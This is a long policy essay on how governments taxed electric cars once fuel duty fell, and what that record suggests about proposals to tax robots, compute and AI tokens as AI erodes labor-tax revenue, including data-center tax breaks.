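New Zealand pays for roads with a petrol tax and a distance charge, which together raise about NZ$4 billion a year. Diesel drivers already paid the distance charge, but electric cars were exempt to encourage people to buy them. The New Zealand Ministry of Transport's *Electric vehicles* explains that the exemption would end in March 2024, around the time electric cars reached 2 percent of the fleet. The Labour government set that date, and the government that replaced it in late 2023 kept it. The NZ Herald reported that both main parties knew the state would lose about NZ$2 billion a year if every driver went electric and stayed exempt.

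Since April 2024, owners of electric cars have paid NZ$76 per 1,000 kilometers, and owners of plug-in hybrids, which also use petrol, have paid NZ$38. The two types' combined share of new light passenger vehicles fell from one in four between January and August 2023 to one in 11 in the same months of 2024, according to the Otago Daily Times (2024).

The distance charge was probably not the main cause of the fall in sales. On December 31, 2023, New Zealand also ended a purchase rebate, the Clean Car Discount, and the tax on high-emission vehicles that had helped fund it. DRIVEN Car Guide's *EV sales plunge, petrol and diesel vehicles surge* (2024) reports that dealers registered 3,469 new battery cars in December and 244 in January, three months before anyone paid the distance charge. Many buyers had brought their purchases forward to get the rebate, which explains some of the January fall.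 But sales stayed weak months later, when that effect should have faded, and the forecasting firm Infometrics thought the rebate had made a substantial difference.

The distance charge may have put off some buyers in January, since they already knew it was coming. However, electric cars remained cheaper to run. NZ Autocar cites an Infometrics calculation that the charge raised the cost of a 170-kilometer trip from NZ$5.50, for electricity alone, to NZ$18, compared with about NZ$40 in a petrol car.

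### Iceland's kilometer fee

Iceland is a harder case because it ended its main tax break for electric cars and began charging them by distance at the same time. Until the end of 2023, it waived up to 1.32 million krónur (about $9,500) of VAT on each new electric car, which the government expected to cost 10.2 billion krónur that year, according to the IEA's *State support for electric vehicle imports*. In January 2024, it introduced a fee of 6 krónur (about 4 US cents) per kilometer for electric cars and 2 krónur for plug-in hybrids. The government argued that road funding could no longer depend on fossil fuels, according to CiTTi Magazine's *Iceland to introduce distance-based charge for clean energy vehicles in 2024* (2023).

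Total new car sales in Iceland fell 60 percent in the first quarter of 2024 compared with a year earlier, and Tesla's fell 88.5 percent in March. Best Selling Cars Blog's *Iceland March 2024* (2024) attributes the drop to both the end of the VAT discount and the new fee. The discount seems to have mattered far more. Someone who drives 15,000 kilometers a year pays 90,000 krónur in fees, so it would take almost 15 years of fees to equal the lost tax break. Electric car policy was not the only problem, since sales of Dacia, whose popular Duster runs mainly on petrol or diesel, also fell 56 percent in March.

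The government replaced part of the VAT discount with grants from its Energy Fund, which received 7.5 billion krónur for 2024. By early 2025, battery cars and plug-in hybrids again made up half of new registrations and more than 18 percent of the light vehicle fleet, according to Road Pricing (2025), a specialist blog.

In January 2026 Iceland extended its per-kilometer fee to all vehicles, whatever fuel they use, at a rate that depends on weight. The Iceland Chamber of Commerce calculates that the change made petrol cars cheaper to run if they use more than 6.6 liters per 100 kilometers, and more expensive if they use less. A charge on distance protects the revenue but removes the reward that fuel duty gave drivers of efficient cars.

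### Britain's mileage charge

In November 2025 Britain announced a per-mile charge that will start in April 2028, at 3 pence for electric cars and 1.5 pence for plug-in hybrids. The higher rate is about half of what the average petrol driver pays per mile in fuel duty. Owners will estimate their mileage in advance and pay along with their annual car tax, and a garage will check the figure at the car's yearly inspection, according to Which?'s *Electric cars and plug-in hybrids to be hit with pay-per-mile tax*. The OBR expects the charge to raise £1.1 billion in its first year and £1.9 billion by 2030–31.

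The OBR also expects the charge to reduce sales, because it makes an electric car more expensive over its lifetime. Autocar's *Budget 2025* reports the OBR's estimate that the charge will prevent about 440,000 electric car sales by March 2031, but that other measures will add 320,000. The same budget increased funding for a purchase grant and raised to £50,000 the price above which electric cars face a surcharge. GB News' *Rachel Reeves dealt major blunder as OBR publishes incorrect car tax figures* (2025) reports that the OBR had to correct some of its first figures on car sales. In December a minister gave Parliament the net figure of 120,000 fewer sales (Parallel Parliament, *Electric Vehicles*, 2025).

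This is the only one of the three countries where anyone has estimated the effect of the charge alone. The estimate is a forecast that depends on an assumption about how strongly buyers respond to lifetime costs, so it could easily be too high or too low. But it does show that the government wants revenue from people who already drive electric cars and is spending some money to keep attracting new buyers.

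### American registration fees

American states had even more reason to act, since most rely on fuel taxes to pay for roads. Most have chosen a flat yearly fee on electric vehicles. The number of states charging one rose from 36 in 2024 to 42 in 2026, according to *State Electric Vehicle Fees April 2024* (2024) and *State Electric Vehicle Fees, April 2026* (2026), both from the road builders' association ARTBA. The fees include $203 in Alabama, $200 in Arkansas and about $57 in Colorado.

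A flat registration fee for electric cars is simple to collect, but someone who drives 3,000 miles a year pays as much as someone who drives 20,000. The fee can also exceed the fuel tax it replaces. Atlas Public Policy's *EV drivers in 36 states pay a surplus of fees each year* (2024) calculates that electric car drivers in most states pay more than petrol drivers do, counting both registration fees and taxes on public charging.

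Dependence on fuel tax seems to explain part of the pattern. A University of Minnesota (2024) study of why states adopt these fees points to efficient cars, poor roads, more electric cars and heavy reliance on fuel tax. Its lead researcher, Camila Fonseca-Sarmiento, said that states which depend heavily on fuel tax "have bigger revenue holes to plug".

There is less evidence on how the fees affect sales. The research group RMI modeled the opposite policy, registration fees that favor electric cars, in the 22 largest American cities and estimated that it could increase adoption there by 39 percent, according to Smart Cities Dive. If buyers respond that strongly to yearly fees, the existing fees must be discouraging some purchases, but the model doesn't measure that effect.

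### Subsidy first, charge later

In New Zealand, Iceland and Britain, the government first subsidized electric cars or exempted them from tax, and charged for road use only once the expected loss of fuel duty became large enough to worry about. Norway waited longest to withdraw its support, and began to cut back its VAT exemption for electric cars only when most new cars were already electric. By 2025 electric cars made up 95 percent of new private cars, according to CMS's *A new era for electric vehicle policy in Norway* (2026). Some American states introduced charges earlier, including Washington, which passed its fee in 2012, when electric cars were rare.

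At first, the loss of fuel duty did little to delay electric cars. Governments wanted them for climate reasons and accepted the lost revenue, which was tiny while few people owned one. As the loss grew, finance ministries took back part of the tax advantage by charging electric car drivers. New Zealand, Iceland and Britain set the charge low enough that an electric car should still cost less to run than a petrol car. Ending subsidies at the same time appears to have reduced sales much more than the charges did, and governments ended the subsidies largely because they too became expensive as sales grew.

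### How far the comparison with AI holds

AI today is in a similar position to electric cars before governments introduced charges on them. A firm that replaces an employee with software stops paying payroll tax on that employee's wages, just as a driver who switches to an electric car stops paying fuel duty. Many governments are also subsidizing the data centers that AI runs on. While adoption is low, the lost revenue is too small for a finance ministry to notice. If governments respond as they did with cars, they will introduce charges only after AI is in wide use, and the charges will be too low to reverse the change.

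The distance charge replaced a tax on fuel, which only some cars use, with a tax on distance, which every car covers. A government can also take a similar approach to work, with a levy on value added or a broader VAT that would apply whether people or machines did it.

But wages are a far larger base. Labor taxes raise about 15 percent of GDP in rich countries, while Britain's mileage charge should raise well under 0.1 percent. A government can let fuel duty shrink for ten years and then fix the problem with one new charge, but it couldn't do that with payroll tax and still pay pensions. Drivers who switch to electric cars also keep driving, so the government can still charge them for the same trips, whereas workers who lose their jobs to software may have little income left to tax.

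Governments promoted electric cars to get cleaner air and lower emissions, but switching from petrol does not necessarily make an economy much bigger. Finance ministers expect AI to increase growth and, with it, tax revenue. This gives them a reason to welcome AI that they never had with electric cars, at least until they can see how much of the growth they can tax.

The tariff record is a better guide to the size of the loss. Countries in Cagé and Gadenne's episodes lost tariff revenue worth 2.9 percent of GDP on average, more than three times the effect on tax revenue in the European scenario by Bastani and colleagues. Rich countries recovered from losses like this, but they had about 12 years to do it. Their ministers also chose when to cut tariffs, so they could introduce the new tax first, whereas firms will decide when to replace workers with AI. In the most extreme American scenario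 by Korinek, Jones and colleagues, the federal government would lose revenue worth about 2.5 percent of GDP in four years, before counting any extra tax on capital income.

Rich countries also replaced their tariffs partly with taxes on wages. If wages are the next tax base to shrink, governments will need to replace that revenue from another source. Many poor countries that cut tariffs before they could tax anything else still hadn't recovered the lost revenue ten years later.

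## Proposals to tax robots, compute and AI tokens

Politicians, economists and the heads of AI companies are already proposing new taxes in response to AI, although tax revenue in rich countries reached a record share of GDP in 2024. By contrast, governments began to charge electric cars for road use only when the lost fuel duty became hard to ignore. Some of the AI proposals would make up for lost labor taxes, some would slow the replacement of workers, and some would give the public a share of the profits. A tax that achieves one of these aims is often poorly suited to another.

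### Bill Gates and the European Parliament

In February 2017, Microsoft co-founder Bill Gates told Quartz that if a robot replaces a factory worker who earns $50,000, the government should tax the robot at a similar level. He wanted to spend the money on work that people do better, such as caring for the elderly and teaching children with special needs. He also thought governments should be willing to slow the adoption of robots for a while to give places losing jobs time to adjust.

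A robot tax that matched the taxes on a worker's wage would be heavy. At the American rates that Acemoglu and colleagues use, a 15.3 percent payroll tax and an average income tax of about 10 percent, the government collects about $12,650 a year on a $50,000 wage. A robot that costs $100,000 and lasts ten years costs its owner $10,000 a year before interest and repairs, so the tax would more than double that annual cost.

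In the same month the European Parliament voted 396 to 123 to adopt a resolution on robots and the law, drafted by Mady Delvaux, a socialist member from Luxembourg. But it rejected her suggestion of a robot tax to fund support or retraining for workers who lose their jobs. The Parliament can't levy taxes itself, so a vote for the tax would only have been advisory.

### Why economists are reluctant to tax machines

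Economists who oppose robot taxes usually start from a 1971 theorem by Peter Diamond and James Mirrlees. They showed that a government should raise revenue by taxing what people earn and buy, not the machines, materials and services that firms use in production. A tax on machines pushes firms toward more wasteful production methods, which leaves the country with less to share out.

This holds even if the government taxes wages heavily. Suppose again that a worker costs a firm 100 and takes home 65, and that software does the same job for 90. Under the theorem's assumptions, the worker moves to another firm, which pays 100 because the work is worth 100 there. The country gets the old job done for 90 and gains new output worth 100, and the government still collects its 35. But if the worker finds no other job, the country has spent 90 on software to replace someone who was willing to work for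 65. The country is 25 worse off, and the government loses its 35. Much of the disagreement about robot taxes is about how often displaced workers find no other job.

The theorem also assumes that the government can set a separate tax rate for every kind of work. Actual income taxes depend on how much people earn, not on whether a machine could do their job. *Should Robots Be Taxed?* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2022) models an economy where older workers in routine jobs can no longer switch occupation and the government can't cut taxes for them alone. A robot tax supports their wages by keeping up demand for routine work. But it would also draw some young people, who are still choosing their careers, into routine jobs with no future. The best robot tax in the model is therefore positive while the current generation of routine workers is still working, and zero once they have retired.

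Costinot and Werning (2023), in *Robots, Trade, and Luddism*, also assume that the government can't tax people differently by occupation. Using estimates of how robots have affected high and low wages in the United States, they calculate that the best tax is between 1 and 3.7 percent of a robot's value. On the $100,000 robot, that is at most $3,700, far less than a tax based on Gates's principle would collect in a single year. South Korea's cut to its automation tax credit made robots about 2 percent more expensive, which is within this range. Costinot and Werning also find that the best tax may fall as automation spreads, even if inequality keeps rising.

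Another argument for taxing automation is that firms can reduce one another's sales when they replace workers. A firm that replaces its staff saves all of their wages but loses only a little of their spending, because they spent most of it elsewhere. If many firms do this at once, they all lose sales. Faivre and Cen (2026), in *Taxing Artificial Intelligence*, credit this argument to Falk and Tsoukalas. It depends on displaced workers staying poor, since their spending would recover if they soon found jobs that paid as well.

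### Korinek and Lockwood's two stages

Korinek and Lockwood (2026), in *Public finance in the age of AI*, ask what the theory implies if AI can do almost all paid work. They divide the future into two stages. In the post-labor stage, wages are a small part of national income, but people still consume most of what the economy produces. In the artificial general intelligence (AGI) stage, AI systems act on their own and use a growing share of output for their own purposes, such as building more data centers.

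They start with the most that a government could collect from wages. If *s* is the labor share and *ε* measures how strongly people cut their working hours when the tax rises, the maximum revenue as a share of output is

*s*/(1 + *εs*)

With *ε* at 0.5, the ceiling is 46 percent of output at a labor share of 60 percent, 26 percent at a labor share of 30 percent, and less than 10 percent at a labor share of 10 percent. Rich countries now raise about 15 percent of GDP from labor taxes. Under this formula, they could keep doing so until the labor share fell to about 16 percent, but the tax rate on wages would then be above 90 percent, so the ceiling would become a practical problem long before a government reached it.

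Korinek and Lockwood therefore want governments to rely on consumption taxes during the post-labor stage. A consumption tax of 25 percent has the same effect as a 20 percent tax on wages combined with a one-time 20 percent tax on existing wealth. Someone with $100 to spend can buy goods worth $80 before tax, whether the $100 came from a salary or from selling shares. So the tax still falls on people's spending when most income goes to shareholders.

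They prefer a consumption tax to a tax on the returns from capital because it doesn't penalize people for waiting to spend. Suppose someone saves 100 at 5 percent interest and spends it after 30 years, when it has grown to 432. With a 25 percent consumption tax, the money buys goods worth 346, 20 percent less than without the tax. Someone who spends at once loses the same share. If the government instead takes 20 percent of the interest every year, the savings grow to only 324, which is 25 percent less, and the loss gets bigger the longer the saver waits. If people save less as a result, an economy run by machines will have fewer machines.

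In their model, a government can always replace a tax on the ordinary return to capital with other taxes that leave nobody worse off. The proof assumes that people can borrow freely and that their earning ability never changes. The second assumption fits poorly here, because AI could change what a lawyer or a programmer can earn within a few years. Korinek and Lockwood also note that other leading economists, including Diamond in a later paper with Emmanuel Saez, favor taxing capital income.

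High consumption taxes encourage people to evade them or to do more for themselves at home. Korinek and Lockwood calculate that the United States would need a consumption tax of about 37.5 percent to replace all its present taxes. If governments can't raise consumption taxes far enough, some tax on capital becomes worthwhile.

A tax on economic rent, meaning profit beyond what investors need, doesn't discourage investment. Korinek and Lockwood want governments to get better at finding and taxing it. Land is the classic source, but they expect others to matter more in an AI economy, such as radio spectrum, unique datasets and the profits of a few dominant companies. A very high profit may instead be the reward for a risky investment, in which case taxing it heavily would deter future ones.

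In the AGI stage, consumption taxes no longer reach enough of the economy. Korinek and Lockwood compare taxing AI systems to harvesting a growing tree. In their simplest model, an AI system owns all the capital, *K*, and uses some of its output for its own goals. It has *RK* left at the end of a year, where *R* is a growth factor. The government takes a share *τ* of this for people to live on, and the system reinvests the rest. People consume *τRK* this year, and the capital next year is (1 − *τ*)*RK*.

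A higher tax gives people more now and less later. Suppose people value consumption a year from now at *β* times consumption today, and that each percentage increase in consumption is worth the same to them. The total benefit then depends on the tax through

ln(*τ*)/(1 − *β*) + *β* ln(1 − *τ*)/(1 − *β*)²

which is largest at *τ* = 1 − *β*. If people discount the future by about 4 percent a year, the best tax is 4 percent. The growth rate doesn't matter in this version, but it does if people are keener to smooth their consumption over time. With growth of 20 percent a year and a common alternative estimate of people's preferences, the best rate rises to about 11 percent.

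The tax falls on the whole stock of capital, not just the profit. If an AI system's capital grows from 100 to 120, a 4 percent tax takes 4.8, or about a quarter of the gain. The calculation assumes that a government can still tax an AI system that owns the economy, which may be the harder problem.

### Their verdicts on particular taxes

The table shows how Korinek and Lockwood judge the main proposals. The important difference is between taxing equipment that firms use for production and taxing services that households buy.

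| Tax | What it falls on | Post-labor stage | AGI stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot tax | Robots that firms own | Only if consumption taxes fall short | Yes, on robots that AI systems own |
| Compute tax | Processors | Only if consumption taxes fall short | Yes, on AI systems' processors |
| Token tax | AI output, such as text or images | Yes, but only on final use | Reaches too little |
| Robot services tax | Services such as cleaning by a household robot | Yes | Reaches too little |
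| Digital services tax | Subscriptions to AI services | Yes, but only on final use | Reaches too little |

Under Korinek and Lockwood's rule, a token tax would apply only to final use. A furniture maker that replaced its bookkeepers with AI would pay no token tax, because the software is a business expense, but a household that subscribed to a chatbot would pay it. The tax would not slow the replacement of workers, and it isn't meant to. Its base would also be small, because firms buy much of the AI that could replace paid work. The government would have to recover the lost revenue through a general consumption tax such as VAT, which customers pay when they buy the furniture.

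Korinek and Lockwood do accept one reason to tax business use, which is to steer inventors toward tools that make people more productive. Korinek and the economist Joseph Stiglitz argue that a tax on technologies that replace workers, including robots, compute and tokens, would have this effect. The benefit can justify some inefficiency in production if governments would find it hard to afterward compensate those who lose out. This reason no longer applies once machines do nearly everything better and people are not worth employing.

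### When office work pays less than manual work

In another recent model, the case for taxing AI depends on which workers are losing out. *Workers' Incentives and the Optimal Taxation of AI* (Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka, 2026) models an economy with office workers and manual workers. AI lowers office wages relative to manual wages, while traditional machinery does the opposite. The government wants to redistribute income, but it sees only what people earn, not what they could earn.

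Suppose office workers earn $40 an hour and manual workers $20. A manual worker earns $800 in a 40-hour week. If the government gives generous support to people earning $800, an office worker can work 20 hours, earn the same $800 and claim the support too. This limits how much the government can redistribute. If AI lowers the office wage to $30, the office worker needs almost 27 hours to earn $800, so cutting hours to qualify for support is less attractive. This makes redistribution easier, so the best policy in the model is to subsidize AI.

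The logic reverses once AI has made office workers the poorer group. If they earn $20 an hour and manual workers earn $25, support goes to office workers, but a manual worker can also qualify by working 32 hours, which pays as much as 40 hours in an office. If AI then lowers the office wage to $15, a manual worker can match an office worker's income in 24 hours. More AI now makes redistribution harder, so the government should tax it and subsidize traditional machinery and manual work. Growiec and colleagues describe the turning point as the moment when office workers start to consider manual jobs.

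The threshold is easier to check than most forecasts about AI, because statistical offices already publish wages by occupation. But the model doesn't specify how high the tax should be, and it leaves out unemployment and foreign owners. Its result is also uncomfortable for a government that worries about its labor taxes today, because the best policy in the model is to make AI cheaper while office workers still earn clearly more than manual workers.

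### Compute taxes

A compute tax falls on the processors that train and run AI, or on the time they spend calculating. Data center owners would pay it when they buy chips, each year they own them, or for each calculation. Engineers count calculations in floating-point operations (FLOPs), each a single arithmetic step. The tax would be relatively easy to collect because it has few payers, and they own large buildings full of expensive machines.

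Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Position*, a paper for the International Conference on Machine Learning, admit that a tax on FLOPs may be easier to audit than the token tax they prefer. They object that a FLOP tax shrinks as software becomes more efficient. If an engineer halves the calculations an AI needs to write a website's code, the tax also halves, although the AI still replaces the same amount of a programmer's work.

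The simplest way to avoid a compute tax is to put the data center in another country and sell the service back over the internet. A country that taxes chips within its borders may end up with the same amount of AI and the same job losses, but fewer data centers. Because data centers can be built elsewhere, many places offer them tax breaks instead. Korinek and Lockwood add that a tax on chip owners would discourage investment, whereas a tax on a chip maker's monopoly profits would not.

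Governments could also cap the total production of robots and compute and sell permits for it. Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026), in *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, describe such a plan by Larsen and colleagues of the AI Futures Project, a research group that writes scenarios of AI development. Countries would agree on the cap, auction the permits to companies and pay the proceeds to citizens as a dividend. Companies would find this charge harder to evade than a tax on profits because they must buy the permits before they build anything. The plan is one of the few current proposals that would deliberately limit how fast AI spreads, and it depends on an international agreement that does not exist.

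In their survey, Growiec and colleagues expect a tax on compute or other capital to keep raising revenue longer than a tax on tokens. AI software costs almost nothing to copy, while the machines it runs on are scarce. As software improves, they expect a growing share of income to go to the owners of processors and robots, and the share that goes to AI services to shrink toward zero. A token tax with the proceeds paid out equally could reduce inequality more than a capital tax at first, because fewer people own AI companies than own other capital, but later it would have almost nothing left to tax.

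### How a token tax would work

A token is a fragment of text, often part of a word, and AI companies usually charge business customers by the number of tokens that a model reads and writes. Irwin and colleagues propose adding a percentage tax to that bill. At a rate of 10 percent, the AI company would pay the government 10 cents on $1 of tokens. The country where the customer is would collect the tax, wherever the data center is. Poorer countries with no AI companies would therefore get revenue from the AI they use.

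They follow Korinek and Lockwood in exempting business use, and would also exempt AI companies with revenue below some threshold. To reassure critics who worry that the tax would hurt innovation, they suggest phasing it in only once AI profits reach transformative levels. With these limits, the tax would raise little money until AI had already changed the economy.

A company could avoid the tax by reporting fewer tokens than it processed, or by claiming to have used a cheaper model. Irwin and colleagues would have the cloud companies that rent out the processors check for this. The cloud companies would first try to verify the count without access to the model. If that failed, they would charge a standard amount based on the type of model and the language, an idea borrowed from Norway's taxes on oil companies. As a last resort, auditors would inspect the model itself. Irwin and colleagues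 concede that nobody has yet solved the technical problems of the first two methods, so for now only the most intrusive one would work. This seems inconsistent with the high score for auditability that they give the token tax in their comparison of robot taxes.

Much of this may be unnecessary. If the tax is a percentage of the bill, a tax office can check invoices, as it does for VAT, without counting tokens. Counting matters if the tax is a fixed amount per token or if customers pay a flat monthly fee for unlimited use, though in the second case the government could tax the fee instead.

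Self-hosted models are a more serious gap. A company can download a free model and run it on its own computers, leaving no bill on which to charge the tax. Irwin and colleagues suggest an international register of advanced chips and monitoring devices built into the hardware, but these would be large intrusions for a tax on ordinary tasks such as summarizing an email. The gap also matters more for businesses, which their proposed tax exempts, than for households, which rarely run their own models. A broad token tax meant to protect jobs would therefore be easiest to avoid for the large employers it is supposed to influence.

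### Objections to taxing tokens

The investor Mark Cuban has suggested a federal charge per token on AI providers. *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (Wossnig, 2026) summarizes the replies, of which Dave Friedman's was the most detailed. Friedman first objects that a token isn't a fixed unit. Each company writes its own tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, so it can reduce the count without doing less work. The same sentence also takes more tokens in some languages than in others, so under a flat charge users in some countries would pay more for the same service.

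Falling prices are a further problem for a fixed charge. Friedman estimates that the price per token falls roughly 200-fold a year. If a government charges $1 per million tokens when they cost $10, the tax is 10 percent. A year later the same tokens cost 5 cents, and the tax is 2,000 percent. If the government lowers the charge in step with prices, it soon collects almost nothing per token. A tax set as a percentage of the price would avoid the soaring rate, but revenue per token would still fall with prices.

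Falling prices also make it hard for a token tax to replace labor taxes. In the earlier example of software that does a $200,000 job for $5,000, a 10 percent token tax raises $500. If labor taxes took a quarter of the analyst's salary, the government loses $50,000. Recovering that from the software would require a 1,000 percent tax, and the software would still be much cheaper than the analyst. A token tax set at the same rate as a payroll tax would therefore raise much less revenue, unless AI companies kept prices high or people used vastly more AI.

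Friedman and Palmer Luckey, the founder of the defense company Anduril, both object that an American tax on American providers would help foreign ones. This objection is right if the government taxes the company that makes the model, but much weaker if it taxes all sales to customers in its own territory, including sales by foreign companies, as countries with VAT already try to do for digital services.

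A foreign government could still punish a country that adopts the tax. The United States threatened tariffs against European countries that taxed the revenue of large digital companies, most of them American. Irwin and colleagues want groups of countries, such as the EU, to act together, since a larger market is harder to threaten.

Irwin and colleagues also answer the objection that cheap AI spreads more widely and benefits more people. William Stanley Jevons observed in the nineteenth century that more efficient steam engines increased coal use, and a tax on AI would hold back a similar expansion. They reply that the risks of unemployment and inequality outweigh the benefit of lower prices. They don't estimate either, and they call for economists to model how much of the tax companies would pass on to customers.

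### AI profits that leave the country

For countries that import their AI, the main question is whether any tax reaches the profits of foreign companies. In the European model by Bastani and colleagues, most of the damage from foreign ownership disappears if governments can tax profits where firms use the capital. Wossnig's simulation, published in June 2026, compares ways to do this.

The simulated country, which resembles the United Kingdom, uses robots for routine work and AI for office work. A foreign company owns the AI models and charges well above cost for them. Domestic firms pay this markup as a license fee, which they deduct from their taxable profit. About 13 percent of the country's output therefore goes abroad each year without any corporate tax. The foreign company spends the money on shares in domestic firms.

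| Policy | Revenue from taxes on capital and AI, % of output | Share of the country's capital in foreign hands, % |
|---|---|---|
| No special tax | 0.0 | 69 |
| 15% tax on income from robots | 1.5 | 64 |
| 10% levy on the value of AI services | 3.7 | 51 |
| 30% tax on the license fee, paid out to residents | 4.0 | 40 |
| Robot tax and AI levy together | 5.2 | 48 |

The robot tax is easy to collect because robots have to be where the work is. But competition keeps the profit on robots low, so the tax misses most of the money. The levy on AI services and the tax on the license fee both reach it. The levy raises the same amount wherever the servers are because it depends on where customers use the AI. Wossnig concludes that driving AI abroad is a real risk for the United States, where the companies are based, and a much smaller one for a country that already buys its AI from abroad.

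Wossnig lists token taxes among those that largely fail to capture the profit. This is true of a fixed charge per token, but not obviously of the tax that Irwin and colleagues propose, which is a percentage of what a customer in the country pays. Their tax is close to the levy that works best for revenue in the simulation.

Several assumptions favor these results. The markup is fixed at 25 percent of the value that office work and AI produce together, a figure Wossnig takes from studies of powerful companies in general. AI services are so large in the simulated economy that a 10 percent levy applies to about 37 percent of output. Even then, the revenue is only about a quarter of what rich countries now raise from labor taxes. The foreign share of capital falls from 69 percent to zero if the owner takes its profits home as goods instead of buying shares.

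Wossnig tests two ways AI companies might respond. If they offer less capable services when the tax rises, output falls to about 78 percent of its untaxed level, and revenue is 5 to 25 percent lower than otherwise. Revenue still rises with the tax rate up to 40 percent, the highest rate tested. If the owner instead books its fees through a low-tax country, revenue from the full set of taxes falls from 7.6 to 5.3 percent of output. The 30 percent tax on license fees is well above what most tax treaties allow.

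Competition would reduce the profits without any tax. If free models become as good as paid ones, foreign companies can no longer charge a large markup, and the country keeps more of its own capital, but the treasury no longer has those profits to tax. Wossnig expects the lasting profits to go to whoever owns the best models, while Growiec and colleagues expect them to go to the owners of processors and robots. A government choosing between a token tax and a compute tax is betting on one of these outcomes, and it will be able to tell from the prices of AI services and chips which was right well before labor taxes have collapsed.

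### What politicians and companies have proposed

By the fall of 2026 there were enough proposals to need cataloging. Brookings published *Taxing artificial intelligence*, by Elena Patel and Aparna Mathur, in October. *34 Ways to Tax AI* (Ramzanali 2026), published the same month, lists options for American local, state and federal governments without recommending one over the others. Ramzanali directs AI and technology policy at the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator, a university research center.

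| Group of taxes | Who pays | Number of options | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data centers | Operators, owners, investors and cloud providers | 10 | Electricity tax, property tax |
| Chips | Data center operators, importers and exporters | 2 | Computer equipment tax |
| Data | Developers of AI models, platforms and data brokers | 3 | Tax on surveillance data |
| AI companies and products | AI companies and business users | 10 | Token tax, tax on AI revenue |
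| Automation | Employers | 4 | Robot tax, layoff tax |
| General reforms | Businesses, investors, heirs | 5 | VAT, higher capital gains tax |

Only four of the 34 options charge employers for replacing people: a robot tax, equal tax rates on labor and capital, a layoff tax and a surcharge for displaced workers. Most of the others charge the companies that build, host or sell AI. These options would affect an employer's decision to replace workers only if those companies passed the cost on.

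Ramzanali argues that AI currently costs public budgets more than it contributes. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI make no profit and so pay no federal corporate income tax. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia make large profits but together received $75 billion in federal tax breaks in 2025. This would be a reason to tax the AI industry even without job losses.

Most of the specific American proposals are meant to share gains or help workers. The table sorts the main ones by principal aim, based on accounts by Wossnig, by Growiec and colleagues, and by Faivre and Cen.

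| Main aim | Who proposed it | What it would do |
|---|---|---|
| Replace payroll taxes or help displaced workers | Gabriel Weinberg, founder of the search company DuckDuckGo | Add 10 percent to token charges and reserve the money for displaced workers |
| | Mallory McMorrow, who ran for the US Senate in Michigan | Tax tokens to pay for an AI Workforce Reinvestment Fund |
| Slow the spread of AI | Larsen and colleagues | Cap robots and compute, and sell permits |
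| Share the gains | Senator Bernie Sanders | Take stock from large AI companies once, to start a public fund |
| | Senator Mark Kelly | Collect contributions from technology firms for workers, infrastructure and the environment |
| | Dario Amodei, head of Anthropic | Charge 3 percent of revenue from the use of AI models |
| | Sam Altman, head of OpenAI | Give the public a share in the returns from owning AI companies |

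Weinberg chose 10 percent because it is close to what American employers pay in payroll tax, so the stated purpose is to treat software more like staff. Massachusetts senator Elizabeth Warren has argued for a tax on the energy that data centers use and left room for bolder measures. An OpenAI policy paper revived Altman's proposal for an American Equity Fund in 2026. The fund resembles the public wealth funds of oil-rich states. Like Sanders's fund, it would raise money through ownership rather than by making each use of AI more expensive.

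Amodei's and Altman's support suggests that AI companies see some tax as likely or as necessary for public consent. It doesn't show that they would accept a tax that reduced the use of their products. A 3 percent charge on revenue is smaller than an ordinary price change in a market where prices are falling this fast.

Few of these ideas have gone beyond speeches and plans. Sanders has introduced a bill, the American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act, but by December 2026 no federal tax on robots, compute or tokens had become law. The closest thing to an AI tax that Faivre and Cen found was a tax on data centers' electricity use, which Virginia lawmakers approved. Some other countries' taxes on digital revenue could serve as a model. The United Kingdom has charged 2 percent on certain digital revenues since 2020, but it designed the tax for search engines, social media and online marketplaces.

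Faivre and Cen point out that the US Congress can pass tax laws through budget reconciliation, which needs only a simple majority in the Senate, whereas most other laws need 60 of 100 votes to overcome a filibuster. A senator who wants to restrain AI may therefore find a tax easier to pass than a regulation. Faivre and Cen also want to use some of the revenue to pay for government oversight of AI, whose funding currently depends on yearly budget decisions.

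A tax on AI use could also change a finance ministry's incentives. A government that taxed a percentage of AI spending would collect more as firms used more AI, and it may become as attached to that revenue as it is to fuel duty. At the rates now under discussion, it would still lose far more in labor taxes from each job replaced by AI than it gained from the new tax. But the gain and the loss would appear in different places in the budget, and a minister could more easily see the AI tax growing than work out how much income tax the same software had cost.

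Voters seem to favor taxing the industry. Ramzanali cites an October 2026 poll by Project 270 in which 64 percent of voters in presidential battleground states supported new taxes on AI and big technology companies. In a June poll for Working Families Power, 69 percent of working-class voters supported taxing large corporations that replace workers with AI to fund support for workers. The wording of that question probably helped, because it paired an unpopular payer with a popular use. Neither question, as Ramzanali reports it, mentioned that customers might pay part of the tax through higher prices.

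The general reforms Ramzanali lists include higher taxes on capital gains and wealth, which wouldn't require a legal definition of a robot, a token or a job that AI has replaced. These taxes would also apply to the gains from AI wherever those gains end up, as long as the owners live in the country, so the taxes would suit the United States much better than the countries that buy its software.

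## Tax breaks for data centers

Most American states give tax breaks to the data centers that AI runs on, even as politicians discuss new taxes on AI. At least 38 states have a special exemption or incentive, according to an analyst at the National Conference of State Legislatures cited by News From The States. States hoped the breaks would bring jobs, investment and property tax revenue. In 2026 several states began to withdraw them, partly because they needed the money.

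### How Virginia's exemption works

Virginia has the largest cluster of data centers in the world, with about 13 percent of global capacity. A business that buys a computer there normally pays sales tax of 6 to 7 percent. The state gets 4.3 percentage points, the local government gets 1, and the rest is a regional tax. Since 2010, large data centers have paid no sales tax on servers, network hardware, cooling equipment or backup generators, according to *Data Centers in Virginia* (2024), a report by the state legislature's audit agency, the Joint Legislative Audit and Review Commission (JLARC).

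To qualify, an operator must normally invest $150 million and create 50 jobs that pay at least one and a half times the local average wage. JLARC estimates that a typical data center of 250,000 square feet costs $250 million to $325 million to build and equip, and that the exemption initially saves its owner $9 million to $15.5 million. Operators replace their servers about every five years, and the new ones are exempt too. Federal expensing is a separate benefit.

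### Why a county can gain while the state loses

Suppose an operator installs $150 million of computer equipment. Without the exemption, the state would collect 4.3 percent of that, or about $6.5 million. With it, the state would rely mostly on taxes that workers pay. A typical data center has about 50 full-time workers, including contractors, who earn an average of about $100,000 a year. If the state collected 5 percent of their pay, it would get $250,000 a year, or $1.25 million over five years. The operator would then replace the servers, and the state would give up another $6.5 million.

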